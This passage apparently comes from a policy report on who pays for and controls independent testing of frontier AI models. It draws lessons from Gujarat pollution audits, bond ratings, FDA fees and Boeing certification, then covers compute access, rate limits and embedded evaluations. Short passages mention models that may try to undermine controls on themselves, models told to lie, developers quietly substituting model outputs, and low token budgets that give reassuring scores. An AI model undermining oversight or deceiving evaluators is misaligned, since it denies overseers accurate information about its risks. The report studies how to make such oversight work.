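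Donors' investments are another problem. METR's stated rule covers gifts from AI companies' employees but doesn't mention investors. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google and co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also took part in that round. Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic, though METR's list mentions only individuals from the firm.

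Investors in Anthropic might want METR to treat that company leniently. They could also gain from a report that damages OpenAI, such as a harsh account of the Hugging Face attack. No public evidence shows that any donor tried to influence a finding, but METR could make donor influence easier to judge by publishing how much each major donor gives and whether that donor holds shares in a company METR tests.

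Personal ties can matter as much as investments. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she was hired to lead it. Money from more donors wouldn't loosen these ties, but it would make any one donor easier to refuse. Unrestricted gifts, which METR receives through the donation site Every.org, also help because the donor doesn't choose the project.

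### Why donations can't pay to test every model

Testing every frontier model would cost more than METR has. In the example of six developers releasing 24 models a year, computing would cost $96 million annually. Spread over three years, METR's $71 million of commitments would provide about $24 million a year for everything, including salaries. Free credits from developers could cover most of the computing, but the evaluator would then depend on the developers' generosity for every test.

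METR doesn't try to test every frontier model. Its list of updates through early November 2026 includes pre-release evaluations of only two models that year, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, along with several reviews of companies' risk reports and monitoring systems.

METR made this choice because it reasonably thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are better at catching misaligned AI than a separate assessment of each model at release, since a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. But this approach is less suited to assessing misuse risks such as biological weapons, which depend on what each new model will explain to a customer and whether its safeguards hold.

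Independent testers may also run short of staff before they run short of money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. METR looks for people who could work at the AI companies, and in an earlier post Barnes complained of the "skyrocketing" pay there. If donors help METR raise its salaries, the companies can respond by raising theirs again.

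Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), followed by $22.7 million of general support in October. The computing grant would pay for three of the illustrative hacking tests, enough to get a second opinion on a few worrying results but not to test every developer's models regularly.

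## Does it matter who pays? Evidence from other industries

Evaluators that refuse developers' fees assume that a fee could change what they report. Researchers have tested that assumption in other industries, and the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff are supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

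*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system with seemingly strong safeguards. The regulator has to recertify audit teams every two years. An audit firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), while factories reported paying 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

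The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They put about half of 473 factories under the new rules at random and left the others under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- *Central payment.* The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
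- *Repeat checks.* Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

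Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those factories kept particles in their chimney smoke within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading would satisfy the rule without looking suspiciously good. Only 19% of the colleges' readings were in that range.

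Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare these firms' readings with the colleges', because that sample is much smaller.

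About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those in the comparison group. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

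Accurate reports gave the factories that polluted most a reason to clean up, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. It seldom used its harshest penalties for small violations.

### How much of the improvement came from the payer

The experiment can't show how much difference the central pool made on its own, because every factory under the new system got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. For instance, if factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would get more work even if a central pool paid the fees.

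When auditors under the new system began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This wasn't a randomised comparison, because the new pay began for everyone at once, but it suggests that rewarding accuracy had an effect of its own.

The repeat checks may also have made auditors more accurate. Audit firms whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate even at factories under the old system, where the factory still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it holds, the possibility of a check can make an auditor more honest without a change of payer.

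The experiment is also an imperfect precedent for an AI levy. The researchers had raised the pool's money for the study, so it doesn't show what happens when the inspected industry finances the pool and can lobby to shrink it. And the experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for the auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

The evidence supports combining neutral assignment, adequate pay and repeat checks, which a version of the AI clearinghouse could do. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300.

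### Standard & Poor's changes its customers

The history of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better grade usually lets the borrower pay less interest. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970.

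*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Better company finances can't explain why the gap closed, since they would have raised Moody's ratings too.

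S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A new rating method applied to all bonds would not easily explain that pattern.

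Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the change, issuer-paid agencies' ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies. S&P's old ratings may have been too harsh. A company that pays for its rating may also give the agency more private information, which would make the rating more accurate.

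An AI developer that has hired a verifier may show it more than it would show an uninvited critic, but may also expect a more favorable report. Verifiers can also get deep access without being paid, as METR did in its arrangement with Anthropic.

More recent comparisons don't favour either payer consistently. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so something other than who pays must explain the difference between them.

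Investors who pay for ratings can bias them too, because an investor that already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings are biased towards what paying clients want, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the ratings. Funding AI safety tests with donations instead of developers' fees could likewise change the direction of the bias without removing it.

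### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

By the early 2000s, issuers had been paying the main agencies for three decades, and the agencies had a profitable new business rating securities built from mortgages and other debts. Banks combined thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the repayments as mortgage-backed securities. They then combined many of these securities, or other debts, into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They divided each CDO into slices, called tranches, and designed the safest to earn the top grade, AAA. The larger the AAA tranche, the more the bank could sell to cautious investors.

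In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) rated by a leading agency. The agency often approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported, and it made the largest increases for CDOs to which the model gave the smallest AAA tranches. CDOs with larger increases were later downgraded more severely. In an earlier version of the paper, Griffin and Tang found that the model's direct output had been more accurate than the published ratings.

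An agency trying to satisfy its clients would produce this pattern. But the study includes no CDOs whose ratings investors paid for, so it can't show that a different payer would have prevented the adjustments.

Duflo and colleagues cite another study by Griffin and Tang, which compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that rated new ones and dealt with the business side. Issuers' fees supported the whole agency, so staff may do better work when they are less involved in sales, even if the funding source is the same. An AI verifier could copy this by separating the people who negotiate contracts from those who write the findings.

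The size of the client seems to have mattered too. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2011) examined whether investors priced mortgage-backed securities from large and small issuers differently. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, the yield spread (the extra interest investors demand for taking a risk) was about 10% higher on large issuers' tranches than on similarly rated ones from small issuers, according to HousingWire's *NBER charges ratings agencies playing favorites*. Investors apparently suspected that the agencies were easier on their biggest customers.

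Issuers paid the rating agencies throughout the mortgage boom, so the decline in rating standards during the boom must have had an additional cause. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) studied mortgage-backed securities issued between 2001 and 2007. It found that ratings contained useful information for the whole period, since riskier deals had a smaller share of highly rated securities, but that the agencies' standards declined between the start of 2005 and the middle of 2007.

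Competition between rating agencies may be one reason their ratings become less reliable. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn found that when a third agency, Fitch, won business from S&P and Moody's, those two agencies' corporate ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Economists distinguish between rating shopping, in which an issuer picks the most generous agency, and rating catering, in which an agency relaxes its own standards to keep up with a generous rival. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that shopping alone couldn't explain the record of AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P. If AI verifiers also relax their standards to match each other, requiring a developer to hire two of them would help less than it seems.

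The agencies also made honest mistakes. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found signs of shopping, as tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded later. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, and the study puts much of the blame on statistical models that didn't account for how a national downturn could make many loans fail together. An agency paid by investors could have used the same faulty model. The faulty model is also compatible with Griffin and Tang's finding that the adjustments made the ratings even worse.

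Some popular statistics exaggerate the payer's influence on ratings. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reports a study of 30 years of Moody's ratings. No country with an A rating defaulted, compared with 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Countries and cities also paid about half as much for their ratings. But countries, companies and pools of mortgages default for different reasons, and a single housing crash can ruin thousands of mortgage securities at once.

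There is a dispute about how badly the mortgage ratings performed. *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig on privately issued securities backed by home loans. Losses on these securities up to the end of 2013 came to less than $350 billion, about 6.5% of the market's value before the crisis, and AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages did fairly well. This is good evidence against blaming the whole crisis on those ratings. It doesn't show that the CDO ratings were sound, because they covered a different and more fragile product.

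### Drug companies' fees and the FDA

In the United States, drug companies pay the regulator that decides whether they may sell their products. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced fees for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had too few reviewers and a long queue of applications. A company can't take its application to a more lenient agency, and it doesn't get its money back if the FDA rejects the application.

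The fees paid for about 600 more reviewers in the first five years. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees probably account for much of the drop, although the FDA also changed how it managed reviews. The fees now cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on regulating human drugs.

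The FDA's user fees are the clearest case of industry money giving an examiner more capacity. By law, the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level, so legislators can't simply replace taxes with industry money. An AI levy would need a similar rule to keep governments funding their institutes.

In return for the drug companies' fees, the FDA committed to act on 90% of applications within a fixed time. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the usual target from 1997 was 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, and that critics had feared the FDA would become too dependent on the companies.

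Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of these deadlines using approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. The 95% interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

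FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no significant link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but defended their conclusion. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons changed little after the fees began. The investigative arm of Congress reported in 2002 that it was about 3.1% for drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% for those approved in the eight years after. A small group of rushed approvals could still do harm without noticeably changing the average. But reviewers may leave doubtful drugs until last, so dangerous drugs could cluster near the deadline even if the deadline caused no mistakes.

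Even if Carpenter is right, his results show the effect of a deadline, and Congress could have attached the same deadline to tax money. He told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that drug safety might improve if approvals depended less on deadlines and more on stable growth in the FDA's resources.

The companies' influence over the deadlines is still a warning for an AI levy. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The early law also allowed the fees to be spent only on reviewing new drugs, so monitoring drugs already on sale needed other funding. AI developers negotiating a levy could similarly ask for quick results before a launch and offer little money for tests afterwards, even though a cheaper or cleverer attack may appear months later. Hassabis's limit of "up to 30 days" would already give an AI body a deadline,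 whoever funded it.

### Boeing employees checking Boeing's aircraft

Engineers on Boeing's payroll did much of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA used to appoint such engineers itself, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them. They still had a duty to represent the FAA's interests.

The FAA relies on aircraft manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work because it can't afford to do it all itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending the practice would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could act for the FAA, while the FAA office that supervised them had around 45 staff.

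The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made it much more powerful during development. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing and didn't fully understand the final version. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in both of the aircraft's fatal crashes.

A House of Representatives committee investigation, published in 2020, found cases in which concerns that Boeing's authorised employees raised inside the company never reached the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

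The survey shows that the people doing the checks were under pressure, but not how much that pressure contributed to the crashes. Boeing had also withheld information from the FAA, and FAA officials made poor decisions. Other aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped certify flew safely for decades, and one disaster isn't enough to establish how often this kind of checking fails.

Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over it. Boeing still pays the people it selects, but under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the people any manufacturer selects, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.

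AI developers' internal safety teams are in a similar position, with fewer protections, since no public agency approves their appointment.

### Where frontier AI fits

The cases differ in who chooses the tester, whether the industry can avoid paying, how many clients there are, and whether anyone discovers a mistake.

| Case | Who chooses the tester | Is the fee compulsory? | Number of clients | Do errors come to light? |
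|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The audit is, but the price is negotiable | Hundreds of factories | Rarely |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Not tested; the study raised the money | Hundreds of factories | Often; colleges repeat a fifth of readings |
| Bond ratings | The issuer | No | Many, but a few large ones in mortgage securities | After defaults, sometimes years later |
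| Drug review | The law; only the FDA can decide | Yes | Hundreds of companies | Gradually, as patients report harm |
| 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA supervision | No fee; Boeing pays salaries | One employer | After two crashes |
| Frontier AI today | Usually the developer | No | A handful of developers | Rarely, unless someone repeats the test |

Frontier AI resembles the weaker arrangements on all four features. Developers usually decide who tests an unreleased model, and most outside testing is voluntary. There are far fewer developers than factories in Gujarat or drug companies in the United States, so a verifier that offends one developer loses a larger share of its possible income than a Gujarat auditor would by offending one factory.

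The Illinois audits will strengthen one of these features, since large developers will have to pay an auditor starting in 2028. But Gujarat's old system also made audits compulsory, and it produced cheap, false reports. Certifying auditors, as in California, wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because Gujarat's auditors already had certificates and could lose them.

Reputation might protect AI testing better than it protected pollution audits, because METR and the other well-known evaluators would lose a great deal if readers stopped trusting them. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a concentrated market, but note that American experience shows concentration isn't enough without oversight. Moody's, S&P and Fitch do at least 95% of the business of rating corporate bonds, according to Penn State, and each had a valuable reputation to protect before 2008.

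Reputation works only if readers can tell good reports from bad ones, which is harder in AI than in the other cases. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places, against a legal limit. Two AI testers may get different results by chance, and a tester can set a low token limit to produce a reassuring score without falsifying anything.

A repeat check in AI therefore needs enough computing to rerun some tests with larger budgets. In the earlier example, where testing 24 models takes $96 million of computing a year, repeating a fifth of the tests would add about $19 million even at the original budgets. That is expensive, but of all the parts of the Gujarat reform, the checks have the strongest case for working even if the factory still pays.

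AI does have the advantage that, once a model is on sale, anyone with an account may catch a false claim about its safeguards within days. Users can't check claims about versions that the developer hasn't released.

### Evidence from AI testing itself

The best-known work on AI evaluators doesn't measure whether the payer changes the result. The ICML study traced who funds evaluations but didn't compare the findings of testers with different funders. Brundage and colleagues compared ways to pay auditors but didn't measure the effect on findings either. METR's footnote about its inquiry at OpenAI is direct evidence of pressure on a tester, but it concerns only one report and doesn't involve a fee.

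Simply comparing existing reports wouldn't show whether payment affects what testers report, because paid and unpaid testers examine different dangers, with different access and token limits. Developers may also hire outsiders for routine tests and invite non-profits in after an accident, which would make the unpaid reports look harsher even if payment had no effect.

An experiment like the one in Gujarat would be fairer but slow. Suppose AI audits had the same rates of false reports as those in Gujarat, 29% under one system and 5% under the other. Researchers would need about 40 audits under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 24 new models a year, that would take more than three years, and it could take longer because models from the same developer aren't fully independent cases.

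In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same criminal offenders from their files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores, even though nobody had offered them more money for a particular answer.

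Researchers could do the same with AI evaluators. They could give a hundred of them identical transcripts and test results, tell half that the developer had commissioned the review and half that a government had, and ask each how serious the danger is. This would need almost no computing, since the runs would already exist. It would show whether knowing who commissioned the review biases how evaluators interpret results, but not whether a tester paid by the developer would have stopped the runs too early.

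## Can testers get enough computing without depending on the companies?

An evaluator with no reason to favour anyone still needs a model to test and machines to run it on. Testers can depend on AI companies in three ways:

- *For money.* Somebody has to pay the computing bill, and a developer may offer to cover it with fees or free credits.
- *For machines.* A frontier model runs on large numbers of specialised chips, many of which the AI companies own or have reserved.
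- *For permission.* Only the developer holds the unreleased model and the helpful-only version, so it decides who may run them.

Testers who get cash from a government, a levy or a donor don't depend on AI companies for money, but they still depend on them for computing unless they can buy or rent suitable machines. Even renting may not make them independent, because the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all build AI models or own part of a company that does.

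Testers with enough money and computing still need a company's permission to test its unreleased models. UK AISI has priority on large public computers, but it can't load an unreleased Claude model onto them unless Anthropic agrees. Christina Knight, who used to advise the American institute, said in a podcast that many independent researchers lack the computing for thorough tests, while the government has the money (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). But the institute could test unreleased models only because OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements to let it.

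### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, and a rate limit capped how much text they could send and receive. They reached the cap quickly and couldn't finish large tests before the release. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, attributed both problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

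A rate limit can keep testers from finishing a test in time, however much money they have. The illustrative hacking test uses 40 billion tokens, which would take about a week of running day and night at a limit of 4 million tokens a minute. If four testers shared the connection equally, each would need four weeks, and a tester with only four days would complete about a seventh of the test.

Testers can manage with a lower limit on tokens per minute if they have more time. A campaign of 20 such tests on one model uses 800 billion tokens, which takes about 20 million tokens a minute over four weeks, or about 110 million a minute over five days. Developers can supply such speeds when they want to. OpenAI, for example, eventually allowed METR 400 million tokens a minute for the Hugging Face inquiry. But a higher limit does little to speed up a single long run, such as Epoch AI's 19-day one, because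 the model has to finish each step before it can start the next.

Technical faults also use up testing time. Brundage and colleagues describe bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that make earlier results invalid. When their machines are overloaded, some providers also switch to a weaker version of the model without telling the tester. A tester who discovers any of these problems on the last day has no time to start again.

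*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what companies had published about their arrangements with outside evaluators. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week of access. No company appeared to have given anyone more than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers adequate for most tests. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

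Longer windows also burden developers, because their staff have to supervise the work for longer and the release may be delayed. The model may change so much during those 20 days that the evaluators test something different from what the public gets. Charnock and colleagues think developers could reduce the burden by agreeing on standard terms and appointing one person to deal with the evaluators.

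Testing earlier could also help. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said on X that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If outsiders tested successive checkpoints during training, they could spread their computing over several months instead of competing for it in the week before a launch. But they would need permission much more often.

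### When more tests can replace deeper access

Most outside testers get black-box access, which means they can send the model text and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and may let testers train the model further. White-box access covers everything, including the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model as of January.

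Deeper access to a model can reduce the computing a test requires. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request. A tester with black-box access has to ask perhaps a thousand times and count the answers, while one who can see token probabilities can directly read the probability that the first word is "yes". The reduction is smaller for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because it could fail along any of a vast number of paths.

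In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured whether auditors can also make up for shallow access with more data or computing. They trained small neural networks as automated auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of the audited model it could see, and how many of the model's answers it received. "Compute" in the study means the auditor's size, so the results don't measure the cost of running a frontier model.

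In one task, an auditor could make up for not seeing inside a model by collecting more of its answers. The task was to estimate how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. More answers usually improved the estimate considerably, while seeing inside the model added little. This makes sense because the difference is an average over the model's answers.

An auditor that saw only the model's final decisions could not detect cheating by the developer. In this experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different query. The researchers measured how often the auditor rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. With only the final decisions, the auditor scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. With full access, the average score rose to roughly 0.7.

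The models in that experiment took only five numbers as input, so the scores don't apply to frontier AI. But testers of frontier models face the same problem. If they see only a model's answers, they may be unable to tell whether those answers came from the model the developer promised, and more money for the same kind of test might not help.

The third task used four downloadable language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The auditor had to spot lies the models had been told to tell. It scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 example conversations but no view of the models' inner layers. With 100 conversations and a view of one layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and a view of one layer, it scored 0.98.

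The auditors did much worse on new kinds of lie, which weakens the argument for deeper access. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lie, more access made the result worse, perhaps because the auditor had learned details specific to its training examples. Testers looking for unfamiliar forms of deception therefore can't assume that access to the model's internals will be enough.

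### Five ways to supply the computing

Testers can get the computing to test a closed model in five main ways, which differ in who could watch the test, who could interfere with it, and what might leak.

| Arrangement | Who could see the test | Who could limit or stop it | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free credits | The developer | The developer, at any time | Someone steals the tester's key |
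| Paid use at list price | The developer, or the cloud company running the model | Whoever runs the model, under its terms of use | Little beyond that of an ordinary customer |
| Reserved capacity on the developer's machines | The developer | The developer, unless a contract or law prevents it | A stolen key with more computing behind it |
| A secure copy on public hardware | The public body; the developer only if the terms allow it | The public body, once it has the copy | Someone steals the whole model |
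| Testing inside the company | The developer | The developer | Evaluators learn or leak trade secrets |

*Free credits* are the simplest arrangement and can come with good access. METR received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought through an API for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR (2026) discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post it published. Testers also have no enforceable right to the credits if the developer reduces them.

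Attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the thieves got no sensitive information. A stolen key to a helpful-only model would be far more dangerous, though the developer could cancel it as soon as someone noticed the theft.

*Paid use at list price* lets a tester get access without identifying itself, which free credits don't. The developer then can't prepare for the test or quietly give the tester a different model. But a customer gets the model only after release and with its safeguards on. A tester that tries to get past those safeguards may lose its account for breaking the terms of use.

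Testers can get some privacy by buying access to models through a cloud company. Amazon runs Anthropic's released models on its own machines and has said that model developers can't see its customers' prompts. But Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so testers who use its service are only partly independent of the companies.

*Reserved capacity* would guarantee a tester a set number of tokens per minute for a fixed period, as some cloud contracts already do for business customers. This would solve the problem of the shared connection. At $5 per million tokens, 20 million tokens per minute would be worth $144,000 a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, so it could afford to provide this capacity for four weeks. Signing the contract years in advance, with a penalty for slow service, would make it harder for the developer to punish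 a tester for its last report. The developer would still decide which version of the model to run.

*A secure copy on public hardware* gives the tester the most control. The developer couldn't slow the test or learn from the prompts what government experts know about weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. This is only a partial precedent, because the model was meant for the laboratory's own research rather than for independent testing by the government.

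The danger is that someone could steal the model, and nobody can recall a stolen copy the way a developer can cancel a stolen access key. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even its owner can't look into, could reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and require everyone involved to be online at the same time. If the developer is one of those parties, it could stop the test by disconnecting. A public institute would also have to adapt its machines to each developer's software, so this option looks more practical for a few important tests than for every release.

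### What testers get inside the company

Testing inside the company can give outside testers everything they lack except control over the terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organizations can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

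Testers have much more time in these pilots than they do before a release. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from the organization will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

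OpenAI's researchers use an average of about $600 worth of tokens a day each, ITPro reports, and some use more than $7,000. If a team of six testers with "employee-like" access used tokens at the average rate, it would use about $300,000 worth over roughly 85 working days. At the higher rate, it would use $3.6 million worth. An allowance set at the average could therefore be too small for a team running long tests on agents.

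Control over people and information is a larger concern. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve the individual assessors in many cases and choose the staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

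Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access.

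Even employee-like access doesn't ensure that the public will see the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites one person familiar with past dealings with the companies, who said that information a company might consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

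METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the evidence might speed up the development that worries METR, but without it readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

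METR could at least list the important evidence it had to leave out. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control and openness about the evaluators' access. It also recommends that each company bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. A second team with the same access could check METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't see.

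### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its parameters. Testers can then run the model on machines they own or rent, examine its inner layers, train it further and repeat a test years later. The developer can't monitor their tests or limit how fast they run them. Testers who can pay for the computing therefore don't depend on the developer, which is why Goyal and colleagues could study lie detection without asking a company for access.

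A tester with a modest budget can rent the hardware. If a model needs 16 chips and each rents for $3 an hour, four weeks would cost about $32,000. A large campaign would need more chips, but the tester could decide for itself how many to pay for.

Testing a downloadable model before release still requires the developer's cooperation, and it matters even more than for other models because the developer can't withdraw copies after people download them. Testers also have to consider what happens when users remove the safeguards through further training, and testing these additional configurations takes more computing.

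However, testing open-weight models can't replace testing closed ones. A public institute could become excellent at testing models it can download and still know little about the most capable model inside OpenAI.

### What a levy would buy

A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of yearly revenue would raise $100 million. That is somewhat more than UK AISI's annual funding, ten times CAISI's allocation, and about seven times what METR received in contributions in 2024. It is also more than the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months of 2026.

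The levy would be a small expense for the companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $90 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in servers and data centres. That is around $250 million a day, so the whole levy would equal less than ten hours of Alphabet's investment.

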